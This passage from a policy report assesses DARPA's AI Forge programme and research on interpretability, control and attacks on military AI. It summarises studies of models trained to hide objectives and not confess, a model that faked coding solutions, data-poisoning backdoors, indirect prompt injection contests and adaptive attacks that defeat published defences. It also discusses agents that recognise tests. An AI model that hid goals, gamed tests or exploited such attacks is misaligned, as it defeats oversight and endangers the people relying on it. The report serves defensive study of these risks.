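Under the stopgap funding, AI Forge can probably continue at last year's rate because it opened in fiscal year 2026. An institute that had received nothing by October would probably count as a new programme and have to wait for a full-year appropriation.

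Even the $4.2 billion for infrastructure is uncertain. The department requested all of it as mandatory spending, which Congress would have to approve through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's recommended annual defence bill includes only $514 million of mandatory spending, so it cannot provide the infrastructure money. The committee also complains that the department is slow to use reconciliation money. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous package, officials had committed only half of its funds.

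### What two earlier programmes delivered

DARPA has previously paid for work on two of the three aims. Its Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, and press reports at the start put the cost at about $70 million. DARPA wanted AI systems that could explain their outputs without losing accuracy, so that users would know when to trust them. Eleven teams built such systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

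The teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people across the programme. In one common design, participants saw an AI system's answers with or without an explanation and then had to predict its next answer or decide whether to accept it. David Gunning, the programme's first manager, and three colleagues summed up the results in a 2021 retrospective. People preferred systems that explained themselves, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough, and a complicated explanation could make them do worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. No single method worked for every kind of user.

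The programme left behind an open-source toolkit, part of which produces saliency maps. These highlight the areas of a picture that most affected a model's output. For the truck that a model mistakes for a missile launcher, the map might highlight the forest clearing. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office later paid for further work on this part for its testers, a real but modest transfer from laboratory to military. DARPA now wants AI Forge to reveal the mechanism behind a model's decision, which saliency maps do not do. The programme also ended before large language models became the main kind of AI in military offices.

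The second programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), dealt with attacks on AI models. DARPA announced it in 2019, and research began the following year. Most earlier defences stopped one known attack but failed against others. DARPA asked for a theory of why models are easy to fool, defences that work against whole classes of attack, and realistic tests. GARD's cost is harder to establish. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described its part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

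In late 2021 the GARD teams released Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under identical conditions. They also released an expanded version of an IBM toolbox and a set of photographs of printed patches that confuse object detectors. By 2024 DARPA was handing the programme's tools to the chief digital and AI office, and IBM has since adapted its toolbox for military testers. Despite its name, the programme did not produce a general guarantee of robustness. In 2026 DARPA still lists defending against attackers who learn and adapt, and measuring robustness credibly, as open problems.

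Both programmes produced useful tools for finding weaknesses but no general method for removing them, which is a respectable result for basic research. Two programmes are a small sample, but their results suggest that AI Forge, whose projects last a quarter as long, is more likely to produce better tests and early prototypes than discoveries that let a commander rely on a model. AI Forge has one clear advantage over its predecessors in that its teams should work with the large models the military is buying, so the results may go out of date less quickly.

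### Whether the research needs public money

DARPA argues that it should pay for research because the hardest defence problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so companies neglect them. As an invented example, suppose a method that stops agents from leaking secret data would cost $10 million to develop, earn each of five AI companies $3 million, and be worth $20 million to the Defense Department. The total benefit is $35 million, but no company will spend $10 million to earn $3 million. If the method will be public, each company also has a reason to wait for another to pay. The department can fund the work alone and still gain $10 million.

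Marge says in DARPA's launch announcement that companies have the models and computing power, while universities have the time for basic research and train the next generation of researchers. Work that needs the strengths of both is hard for either to do alone.

Companies already pay for much of this research, so public money may replace private money instead of adding to it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have teams that study the inner workings of their models, and any business that lets an AI agent read its email wants the agent to ignore instructions planted by a criminal. This replacement is less likely for problems that few private customers have, such as an agent that works across several levels of secrecy, or an attacker with the resources of a state. AI Forge covers both kinds of problem, and the case for it would be stronger if the Governing Council favoured those that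 few private customers have.

Private funding can also disappear quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team leading that research less than a year later.

A government with $800 million in contract ceilings could also create the commercial payoff itself by refusing to buy models that fail a test of control or robustness. Companies would then have to pay for the research themselves, and would probably recover the cost through their prices. This works well when engineers know roughly how to meet the requirement, but if the problem is unsolved, suppliers will either decline to bid or argue for an easier test. Many of AI Forge's problems are unsolved, and a research grant is the better tool for those.

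Another objection is that academics may lack access to the computing and models they need. In the AI Action Plan, the White House acknowledged that large-scale computing usually requires long contracts "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics", and that rigorous academic work often depends on access to a model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. AI Forge partly addresses the first problem. Its published rules for the first round mention cloud computing and model credits but do not promise anyone the weights of a company's best model. Credits are enough to study a model's behaviour from the outside, but a team that wants to trace the cause of a decision inside the model would need the weights or special tools from the developer. Otherwise it would have to use an open model, and its findings might not hold for the closed models that the military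 buys.

The research duty in NSPM-11 depends on appropriations and may never be funded. An agency that starts no new research can therefore say that Congress gave it no money to do so. Congress could remove that justification by giving the research its own line in the appropriations act and requiring each agency to report each year what it spent.

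## What interpretability and control research can deliver

Solving one of AI Forge's ten original challenges on interpretability and control would give a military operator a practical capability, such as finding the cause of a wrong answer or reliably stopping an agent mid-task. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, a set of slides from August, Marge (2026) says that commercial models currently make opaque decisions and that their safety filters fail under stress.

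The revised list on GovSignals keeps most of these aims under different headings and adds a challenge on controlling AI systems that run research and experiments by themselves. Automated explanation and software component tracking no longer have their own headings.

### How researchers look inside a model

An AI model turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers of calculation to produce an answer. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Anyone with the model's weights can record all of them, but they are hard to interpret because a single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things.

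Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many units that match something a person can name, such as a forest clearing. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a mixture of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary depends partly on chance, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, advises researchers to repeat an analysis with different random starting points and separate the findings that recur from those that don't.

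An active feature is only correlational evidence of how a model makes a decision. A model can represent a clearing in its activations, for example, without using it to decide anything. To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers change the feature and see whether the output changes.

Suppose the image model described earlier mistakes trucks carrying pipes for missile launchers in 100 photographs. It gives them an average launcher score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two features are active in nearly every photograph, one for long tubes and one for forest clearings. Analysts switch off a feature by setting it to its average value in unrelated pictures, then run the photographs through the model again.

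| Change inside the model | Average launcher score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Tube feature off | 0.76 |
| Clearing feature off | 0.16 |
| A randomly chosen feature off | 0.78 |
| Everything off except the clearing feature | 0.56 |

Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of a behaviour that disappears without the feature:

necessity = 1 − (score with the feature off ÷ original score)

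Switching off the clearing feature removes 1 − 0.16/0.80 = 0.80 of the behaviour, while switching off the tube feature removes 1 − 0.76/0.80 = 0.05. The tube result is hardly larger than the effect of switching off a random feature, which rules out the obvious explanation that the model mistook pipes for launch tubes. Sufficiency is the share of the behaviour that remains when everything else is switched off. For the clearing it is 0.56/0.80 = 0.70, so the clearing alone accounts for most of the label.

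A third measure, specificity, is the share of a feature's total effect that falls on the output being studied. Suppose switching off the clearing feature also lowers the model's scores for helicopter landing sites by 0.20 and for logging camps by 0.16. The launcher score fell by 0.64, so the feature's specificity is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.20 + 0.16) = 0.64. Engineers who deleted the feature to fix the launcher error would also make the model worse at finding landing sites.

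Analysts can also predict from the test that the model will tend to miss a real launcher parked in a city street. They could have predicted this without looking inside the model, by pasting the truck onto a picture of a street and comparing the scores. Internal methods are worth using only if they reveal something that such outside experiments do not.

### What an operator would gain from interpretability

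DARPA wants causal tests of this kind to work on models in mission-critical settings, so that operators can predict, explain and audit what a model does. Barez and colleagues propose a measure of whether an explanation helps: the share of a model's answers that people predict correctly with the explanation, minus the share they predict correctly without it. If officers who know about the clearing predict 80 of 100 new answers, and officers who don't know predict 65, the explanation raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. DARPA could require a minimum score on this measure as proof of success, but its guide doesn't include one.

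Some failures develop over many steps, so there is no single wrong answer to explain. An agent that plans supplies might read a depot's fuel stock in litres as gallons at step 12, and at step 340 send out a convoy without enough fuel. DARPA wants tools that can trace such a failure back to its source without access to the model's internals, which would suit the closed commercial models that the military buys. Investigators could test a tool's finding by correcting step 12 and rerunning the later steps, perhaps 20 times because a model may act differently each time. If the convoy had enough fuel in 18 of those runs, but in only 2 of 20 when they corrected a different step, they would have strong evidence that the error at step 12 caused the failure.

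Replaying an agent's actions requires a full record of what it saw and did. DARPA wants records that let an auditor trace an agent's goals, plans, use of tools and changes to its memory. Conventional software can already log every file that an agent opens. An agent's reasons are harder to record, because its written plan may not match the computation that produces its actions. One fair test would be to give auditors records from agents with and without known faults, then count how many faults they traced correctly and how many they reported that did not exist.

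GenAI.mil has more than a million users, so experts cannot analyse each decision by hand. DARPA therefore also wants automated explanations that suit different jobs and cover text, images, sound and other sensor data. An image analyst might need to see the clearing outlined in the photograph, while a commander might need only a warning that the label is unreliable. DARPA acknowledges that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and asks for continuous verification to catch them.

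Verification is difficult because the explainer is often another AI model with faults of its own. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines language models that learn to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers trained some of these explainers on models that constantly carried one hidden concept. The study describes "blind spots" for particular concepts in these explainers, rather than specialisation in the hidden one. An agency that tuned an explainer to its own systems would therefore have to retest it.

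DARPA's list of interpretability problems also included how to check scientific results from AI systems that know more than the people checking them. This problem mostly concerns evaluation, and the revised list moves it to AI assurance. DARPA wants each result to come with a package of evidence that combines expert and AI judgements and identifies errors. An army laboratory could then repeat the experiments behind a new material even if none of its chemists understood how the model had found it.

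### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can score an audit only if they know the right answer, so they often train a model to hide a behaviour and then see whether an auditor finds it.

One of the clearest successes is in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). The researchers made three small add-ons, each with a hidden objective, for two language models, Mistral and Qwen. One add-on made a model promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. Another made it argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, an obsolete theory of planetary motion. The researchers compared activations from conversations in which the objective appeared with those from ordinary conversations. In the dessert case, the features that differed most responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes", which revealed the objective. Suppressing the features they found cut the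 models' expression of the hidden objectives from 1.000 to 0.000, averaged over both models and all three objectives.

This was a causal test like the one on the launcher, and the result was about as clear as anyone could hope for. However, the researchers already had prompts that brought out each objective. An inspector given an unfamiliar model would first have to find such prompts.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

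The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which uses a second model to write many varied prompts and collect the replies, raised the success rate to 58.0% without access to activations. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but made results slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confession.

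Internal features helped in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator found this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy and find the bias in 8 runs. Two tools that needed no internal access succeeded in 15.

Part of the problem was that the investigator used clues poorly. For example, features about competitive programming pointed to a model that faked solutions to impossible coding problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of such clues, so their figures probably understate what the tools could do for an expert.

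In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's own explanations help predict its decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten facts. In one scenario, the decision was whether to violate a safety policy, and the facts included whether logging was on. Some models learned to give the true rule as their reason, some learned to give a false one, and others were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI predictor then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 more. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

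| Reason the model learned to give | Ten examples alone | With the model's reason | With the best internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| True | 73.0 | 81.8 | 79.4 |
| False | 75.0 | 73.1 | 78.7 |

A true reason improved predictions by almost nine points and did slightly better than the best internal tool. A false reason made them about two points worse, which is within the margin of error. However, the predictor cited facts from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance, which is firmer evidence that false reasons misled it.

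The best internal tool, relevance patching, estimates how much each fact affects the decision. Zhong and colleagues found no reliable benefit from sparse autoencoders, from tracing circuits (chains of connected features), or from the logit lens, which shows the answer a model would give if it stopped at an earlier layer. Their analysis of one scenario helps to explain why. Unlike relevance patching, the logit lens picked up what the model represented rather than what it used. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores but only 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mostly on which fact was being tested.

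They also proved that no internal tool can raise accuracy by more than √(I/2), where I is the information, in natural-log units, that the tool adds about the model's next decision beyond what the examples and the stated reason already reveal. If the tool adds 0.02 units, the gain cannot exceed 10 percentage points. Even a tool with full access to the model gives no gain if it adds no information.

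It is unclear how far results from planted behaviours apply to behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this limitation for the whole method, and notes that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training leaves a clearer trace than ordinary training, so accidental faults could be harder to find. The models in *Pando* have about 2 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and a larger model might explain itself better or mislead more skilfully.

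### What the control challenges ask for

Each of the control challenges would cost somebody time, which matters in a department whose leaders are pressing for speed.

DARPA attributes many AI failures to problems of intent rather than ordinary software bugs. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, or a model may learn a goal that fits its training but not a new situation. A model that could detect when it was likely to be wrong could hand the decision to a person. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A version that can defer passes 150 questions to an officer, including 80 of the 100 it would have got wrong. That leaves 20 errors in 850 answers, a rate of 2.4% instead of 10%. A model that deferred at random would still be wrong about 10% of the time, so the lower rate is good evidence that the model can identify questions it is likely to get wrong. Testers would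 need to repeat the comparison in unfamiliar conditions, where deferring matters most. At two minutes a question, the officer would spend five hours on the 150 referrals.

Provenance is a verifiable record of where each part of a system came from. Before they approve a system, officials want to know what is running, which parts an AI wrote, and what has changed since the last version. AI agents now write code and training data for other AI systems, so a mistake can pass through several of them before anyone notices. An inspector could test the record by asking a second team to rebuild the system from it and checking that both versions behave alike. Each update takes extra work, because the new version needs fresh records and a comparison with the old one. DARPA argues that good records would still speed up deployment overall, because officials could approve a small change without repeating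 all their earlier work.

To contain AI agents, DARPA wants limits on their actions, permissions and flow of information, preferably with proof that the design is secure. A proof would be strong evidence about the design, but it would not rule out an administrator granting the wrong permission, so testers would still have to examine each installation.

DARPA acknowledges that checking every action before it happens could cause "prohibitive latency". If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each check lasts two seconds, the checks take 33 minutes. Checking only the 50 riskiest actions in advance would take under two minutes. This approach depends on sorting actions correctly by risk, because checking the other 950 afterwards can reveal a leak but not undo it.

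DARPA also wants systems that can correct or pause an agent while it works, without disrupting the mission. Evidence that such a system works would have to include how often it catches a real deviation, how quickly it acts, and how often it interrupts an agent that was doing nothing wrong. False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. If one action in 10,000 is a real deviation and the system wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real deviation. An operator might reasonably stop paying attention to them.

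The remaining challenge is to build tests that predict how an agent will perform in use. DARPA says that today's fixed benchmarks do not do this credibly, partly because capable agents can learn that they are in a test. The best evidence that a test is predictive would be a forecast, made before an exercise, that matched the failures in the exercise. Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 missions, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, in conditions that represent its real missions. At ten minutes each on a single test rig, these trials would take about three weeks of continuous running. DARPA hopes to estimate the risk of rare, catastrophic failures through deliberate disruption. This could reduce the number of trials but would require assumptions about which disruptions matter.

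### What a commander can rely on today

A commander can rely on a log of an agent's actions if conventional software writes it and the agent cannot alter it. The log will show which messages the agent sent, but not why it sent them. A commander can also rely on physical separation, because an agent on a computer with no connection to a secret network cannot copy files from that network. Limits set in software need more testing before a commander should trust them as much.

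A measured error rate is useful as long as conditions resemble those of the test. The launcher model's error rate, for example, would become misleading as soon as launchers moved into cities. Tools that examine a model's internals can give specialists reasonable leads to confirm by other means, as the investigator did with the bias against AI regulation. But a military user without the model's weights has to rely on the supplier's analysis.

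A clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden bias. Suppose one model in ten has such a bias, and an auditor finds it 58% of the time, the best overall rate in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a bias falls from 10% to about 4.5%. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 22.2%, and at that rate the chance would fall only to about 8%.

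A commander should not treat a model's stated reason as the cause of its decision. True reasons were the most useful help available in *Pando*, but a user who sees only the text cannot easily tell them from false ones. There is also no good evidence yet that a general-purpose model will reliably ask for help when it most needs it. If a plan's safety depends on the model noticing its own mistakes, the commander should also assign a person to look for them.

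### Whether a mandate should require explanations

The main policy dispute is whether the government should require explanations from military AI or only measured reliability. NSPM-11 requires reliability and does not mention interpretability. Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) go further in *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, repeating a proposal from their organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, that government buyers should prioritise interpretable AI, especially for high-stakes uses. Under this preference, an agency could still buy an opaque model that performed much better.

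The best argument for requiring explanations is that an enemy can change the conditions under which a model was tested. A model that detects launchers might be right on 99% of test photographs because every launcher in them stood in a clearing, then fail when the enemy parks launchers in streets. A causal test could reveal that weakness beforehand, even if the test set included no streets. Explanations also matter after a strike kills civilians, because investigators need to know whether the cause was the model, its data or an officer's decision, and they cannot determine that from an average error rate.

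Supporters of measured reliability can point out that people often depend on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, with good evidence from patients that it did. A strict duty to explain might also exclude the most capable models, since nobody can yet fully explain what causes their decisions. A loose duty would be worse in some ways, because a supplier could satisfy it with a model that writes a plausible explanation after each answer.

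Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a claims-based approach to AI assurance for the Defense Department that could accommodate either side. It is meant to field effective systems quickly without overlooking critical risks. A developer states what a system will do and supports each statement with evidence. Test results are enough to support a claim about performance in tested conditions. To support a claim that the model relies on the vehicle and not the scenery, the developer could use a causal test of the model's features, external experiments that move the vehicle, or both.

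A general duty to explain is harder to defend because explanations can create misplaced trust. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the dangers of interpretability research. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave participants AI advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. In DARPA's Explainable AI programme, by contrast, explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. The difference may come from the kind of explanation. Users can spot an error when a map of the image areas a model relied on highlights the forest instead of the truck. A well-written argument for the wrong answer can hide the error.

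A sensible mandate would require measured reliability from every system, and also causal evidence where an enemy can choose the conditions. It would require separate tests of any explanations shown to operators. An average score is not enough for these tests, because explanations can raise it while leading operators to accept more wrong answers. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, operators accept 80 of the right answers and reject 6 of the 10 wrong ones, making 86 good decisions. With fluent explanations, they accept 88 right answers but reject only 3 wrong ones, making 91 good decisions. The number of wrong answers they accept, however, rises from 4 to 7. If the answers are targets, testers should report the number of wrong answers accepted separately and give it more weight.

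## What is known about resisting attack

An ordinary reliability test estimates how often a system fails when conditions vary by chance. Suppose a launcher detector misses one launcher in 1,000, always because of a rare pattern of dirt and shadow on the roof. An enemy who discovers the pattern, which would make them what DARPA calls a "thinking adversary", can paint it on every launcher and raise the miss rate to nearly 100%.

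Such an adversary also studies the defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences for language models. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or automated methods that ignored how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two defences, the success rate was as low as 1% with the fixed list and above 95% with adapted attacks. They gave themselves ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

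### Where an attack can enter

An enemy can corrupt the data a model learns from. The model may then behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or marking. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor or trojan. If the model keeps learning after deployment, the enemy can keep feeding it bad data.

Deceptive inputs, such as the painted roof, change the data a model receives but not the model itself. Attackers can also manipulate an agent through the documents, emails and web pages it reads. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the captured document with a planted instruction was an example. An enemy may take over one agent in a group and use it to mislead the others. A captured scout drone could report false positions to the rest of its swarm.

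AI Forge's original five robustness challenges cover all of these:

| What the enemy attacks | AI Forge challenge | What DARPA wants |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Resilience to training data compromise | Limits on the influence of suspect data, and tests that reveal a backdoor even if nobody finds the data behind it |
| Learning in service | Hardening continual learning systems | Ways to tell an attack from a real change in conditions, and to remove bad data without full retraining |
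| Inputs, and material an agent reads | Defending interactive AI from adaptive adversaries | Defences that notice an attacker's probing and respond while the system runs |
| Members of a group | Active defence protocols for multi-agent systems | Protocols that still work when some members are untrustworthy |
| Any of these | Credible benchmarking for adversarial robustness | Common measures that certifying officials can trust |

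The challenge on continual learning rests on DARPA's debatable judgement that the benefits of learning during deployment outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow for a changing battlefield. DARPA gives no figures to support this, and a commander could reasonably prefer a model that adapts slowly but that the enemy cannot retrain.

### A guarantee for images

Mathematics can rule out some deceptive images altogether. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the top answer has probability at least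 p under this noise, no change to the picture smaller than the radius R can alter the system's answer:

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 this is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof assumes the classifier most favourable to the attacker. If the attacker shifts the picture by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies shifts too, but it still overlaps the old cloud. That classifier has a flat boundary between two labels, at right angles to the shift, and the share of copies that keep the original label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With d = 1 this is Φ(0.326), about 63%, so the original label still has a majority. At d = 1.16 the share reaches 50% and the guarantee ends.

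The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker could change 100 pixel values by about 29 of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by about 9 levels. Spread over a whole colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the change would be less than one level per value, too little to see. But if a roof fills 50 by 50 pixels and painting it changes each pixel by 100 levels in a single colour, the distance is about 19.6, some 17 times the radius. The guarantee therefore covers subtle tampering with an image file much better than it covers paint on real objects.

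It also costs accuracy, because noise strong enough to drown out an attack hides some of the picture as well. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

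Later researchers improved these figures, reaching 71% at a radius of 0.5 in 2022. The method remains slow because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate it. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, it must classify at least 688 noisy copies of one picture, even if every copy gets the same label.

The radius does not carry over to language models. Text consists of separate words, and a word such as "north" cannot be changed by 3%. A small change in wording, such as dropping the "not" from "do not fire", can also change the meaning completely. Researchers have built versions for text that certify that a label will stay the same if, for example, a few words are replaced with synonyms, but an enemy who plants a whole paragraph in a document goes far beyond such a limit. A chatbot or agent also produces long answers and actions instead of choosing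 one label from a list, so it is unclear what would have to stay the same for a certificate to hold.

### Backdoors in training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control some percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

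Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor in a language model, but 250 were enough at every model size they tested. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would control 0.1%, which for these models would mean about 155,000 documents. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models that had already been trained. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a model would obey harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

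Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent leak files in one particular setting might need more documents. Companies also train their models further before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive that, though continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. The study is still strong evidence that a model's size does not protect it. DARPA calls guaranteeing clean data for models trained on internet text "likely intractable".

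If buyers cannot check the data, they can try to inspect the finished model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, began its TrojAI programme for this purpose in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests in which NIST and other testers trained both clean and trojaned models, and research teams submitted detectors without seeing the models in the final test. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5.

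The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is quick but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It did best in the later contests but needs much more computing power.

In a 2024 contest on language models, detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0, but every trigger in those models worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the score fell in the worst case to roughly that of guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier contest on question answering, weaker triggers lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. But an enemy with several chances may accept a weak trigger, since one that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working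 at least once in ten tries.

The detectors also flagged some clean models as trojaned, because many of these models had accidentally learned shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass. In one sense the flags were correct, since an enemy can exploit an accidental shortcut as well as a trojan. The launcher model that relied on forest clearings had this kind of fault.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain that the model is clean. They describe large language models as a "security crisis" because there are too many possible triggers to search. The programme barely studied agents or models with more than seven billion parameters, so its best scores are weak evidence about the frontier models on GenAI.mil.

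### Agents that read hostile text

The largest body of evidence on agents comes from public contests run by Gray Swan AI, a security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the company held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, and about 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the attacks against 19 models. A single try produced violations in 20% to 60% of the situations tested. For most models, ten tries produced violations in nearly all of them.

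A second contest tested only hidden instructions. It was harder for attackers because in most scenarios they also had to keep the agent from giving the user any sign that something was wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout the contest, so the attackers had not run out of ideas when it ended.

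Contestants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know. But they had only one turn to deceive the agent, while a real attacker could build up a deception over several.

Gray Swan has since run the contest regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for a new version. By the autumn, attacks collected in the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

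Google DeepMind's own researchers doubted that this meant the problem was solved. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker from cooperating AI agents and tested it in 100 simulated tasks. Its strongest configurations succeeded even against models that had looked robust in the public contests. Every model tested resisted less well as the attacker became more capable. The planted instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, so a model might have refused something plainly dangerous. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that normally surround Gemini, so the complete product may resist attacks better than the model did alone.

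Other figures from 2026 vary widely. OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol show direct attacks succeeding about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) found that attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average across many models, including 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The two tests used different attacks and tasks, so models should not be ranked by comparing figures between them.

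There is less evidence on groups of agents. One promising design is Multi-CaMeL, a safeguard for agents that pass work to each other. According to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026), no attack succeeded against it in one set of tests. In another set, the agents' task completion rate was a modest 3.2 percentage points lower than with separate safeguards for each agent. But several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also had attack success rates near zero at first, so Multi-CaMeL needs to be tested against the same kind of attacks before anyone relies on it.

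### Weapons and vehicles in the field

Most experiments on deceiving AI take place in laboratories, where the attacker controls the lighting, the data and often the model itself. Mud, distance and a moving vehicle could defeat an attack that works on a clean photograph, or they could make the system easier to fool. DARPA's page on *SABER*, its programme on this question, describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown".

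SABER is meant to create a red team, a group that plays the enemy, for AI in military vehicles. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month programme of four stages, each with an experiment. The red team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. The test systems include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will have to consider effects on several sensors. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the target, to show how much an enemy's knowledge matters.

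Using several sensors should make deception harder, since paint that hides a launcher from a colour camera may not hide its engine heat. DARPA's SABER programme could establish how much harder. Proposals were due in May 2025, so a 24-month programme would run until at least mid-2027, and DARPA does not appear to have published any results. Until it does, officials who approve a vehicle have to extrapolate from laboratory work, including the tools from DARPA's earlier GARD programme.

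### Whether the law could set a threshold

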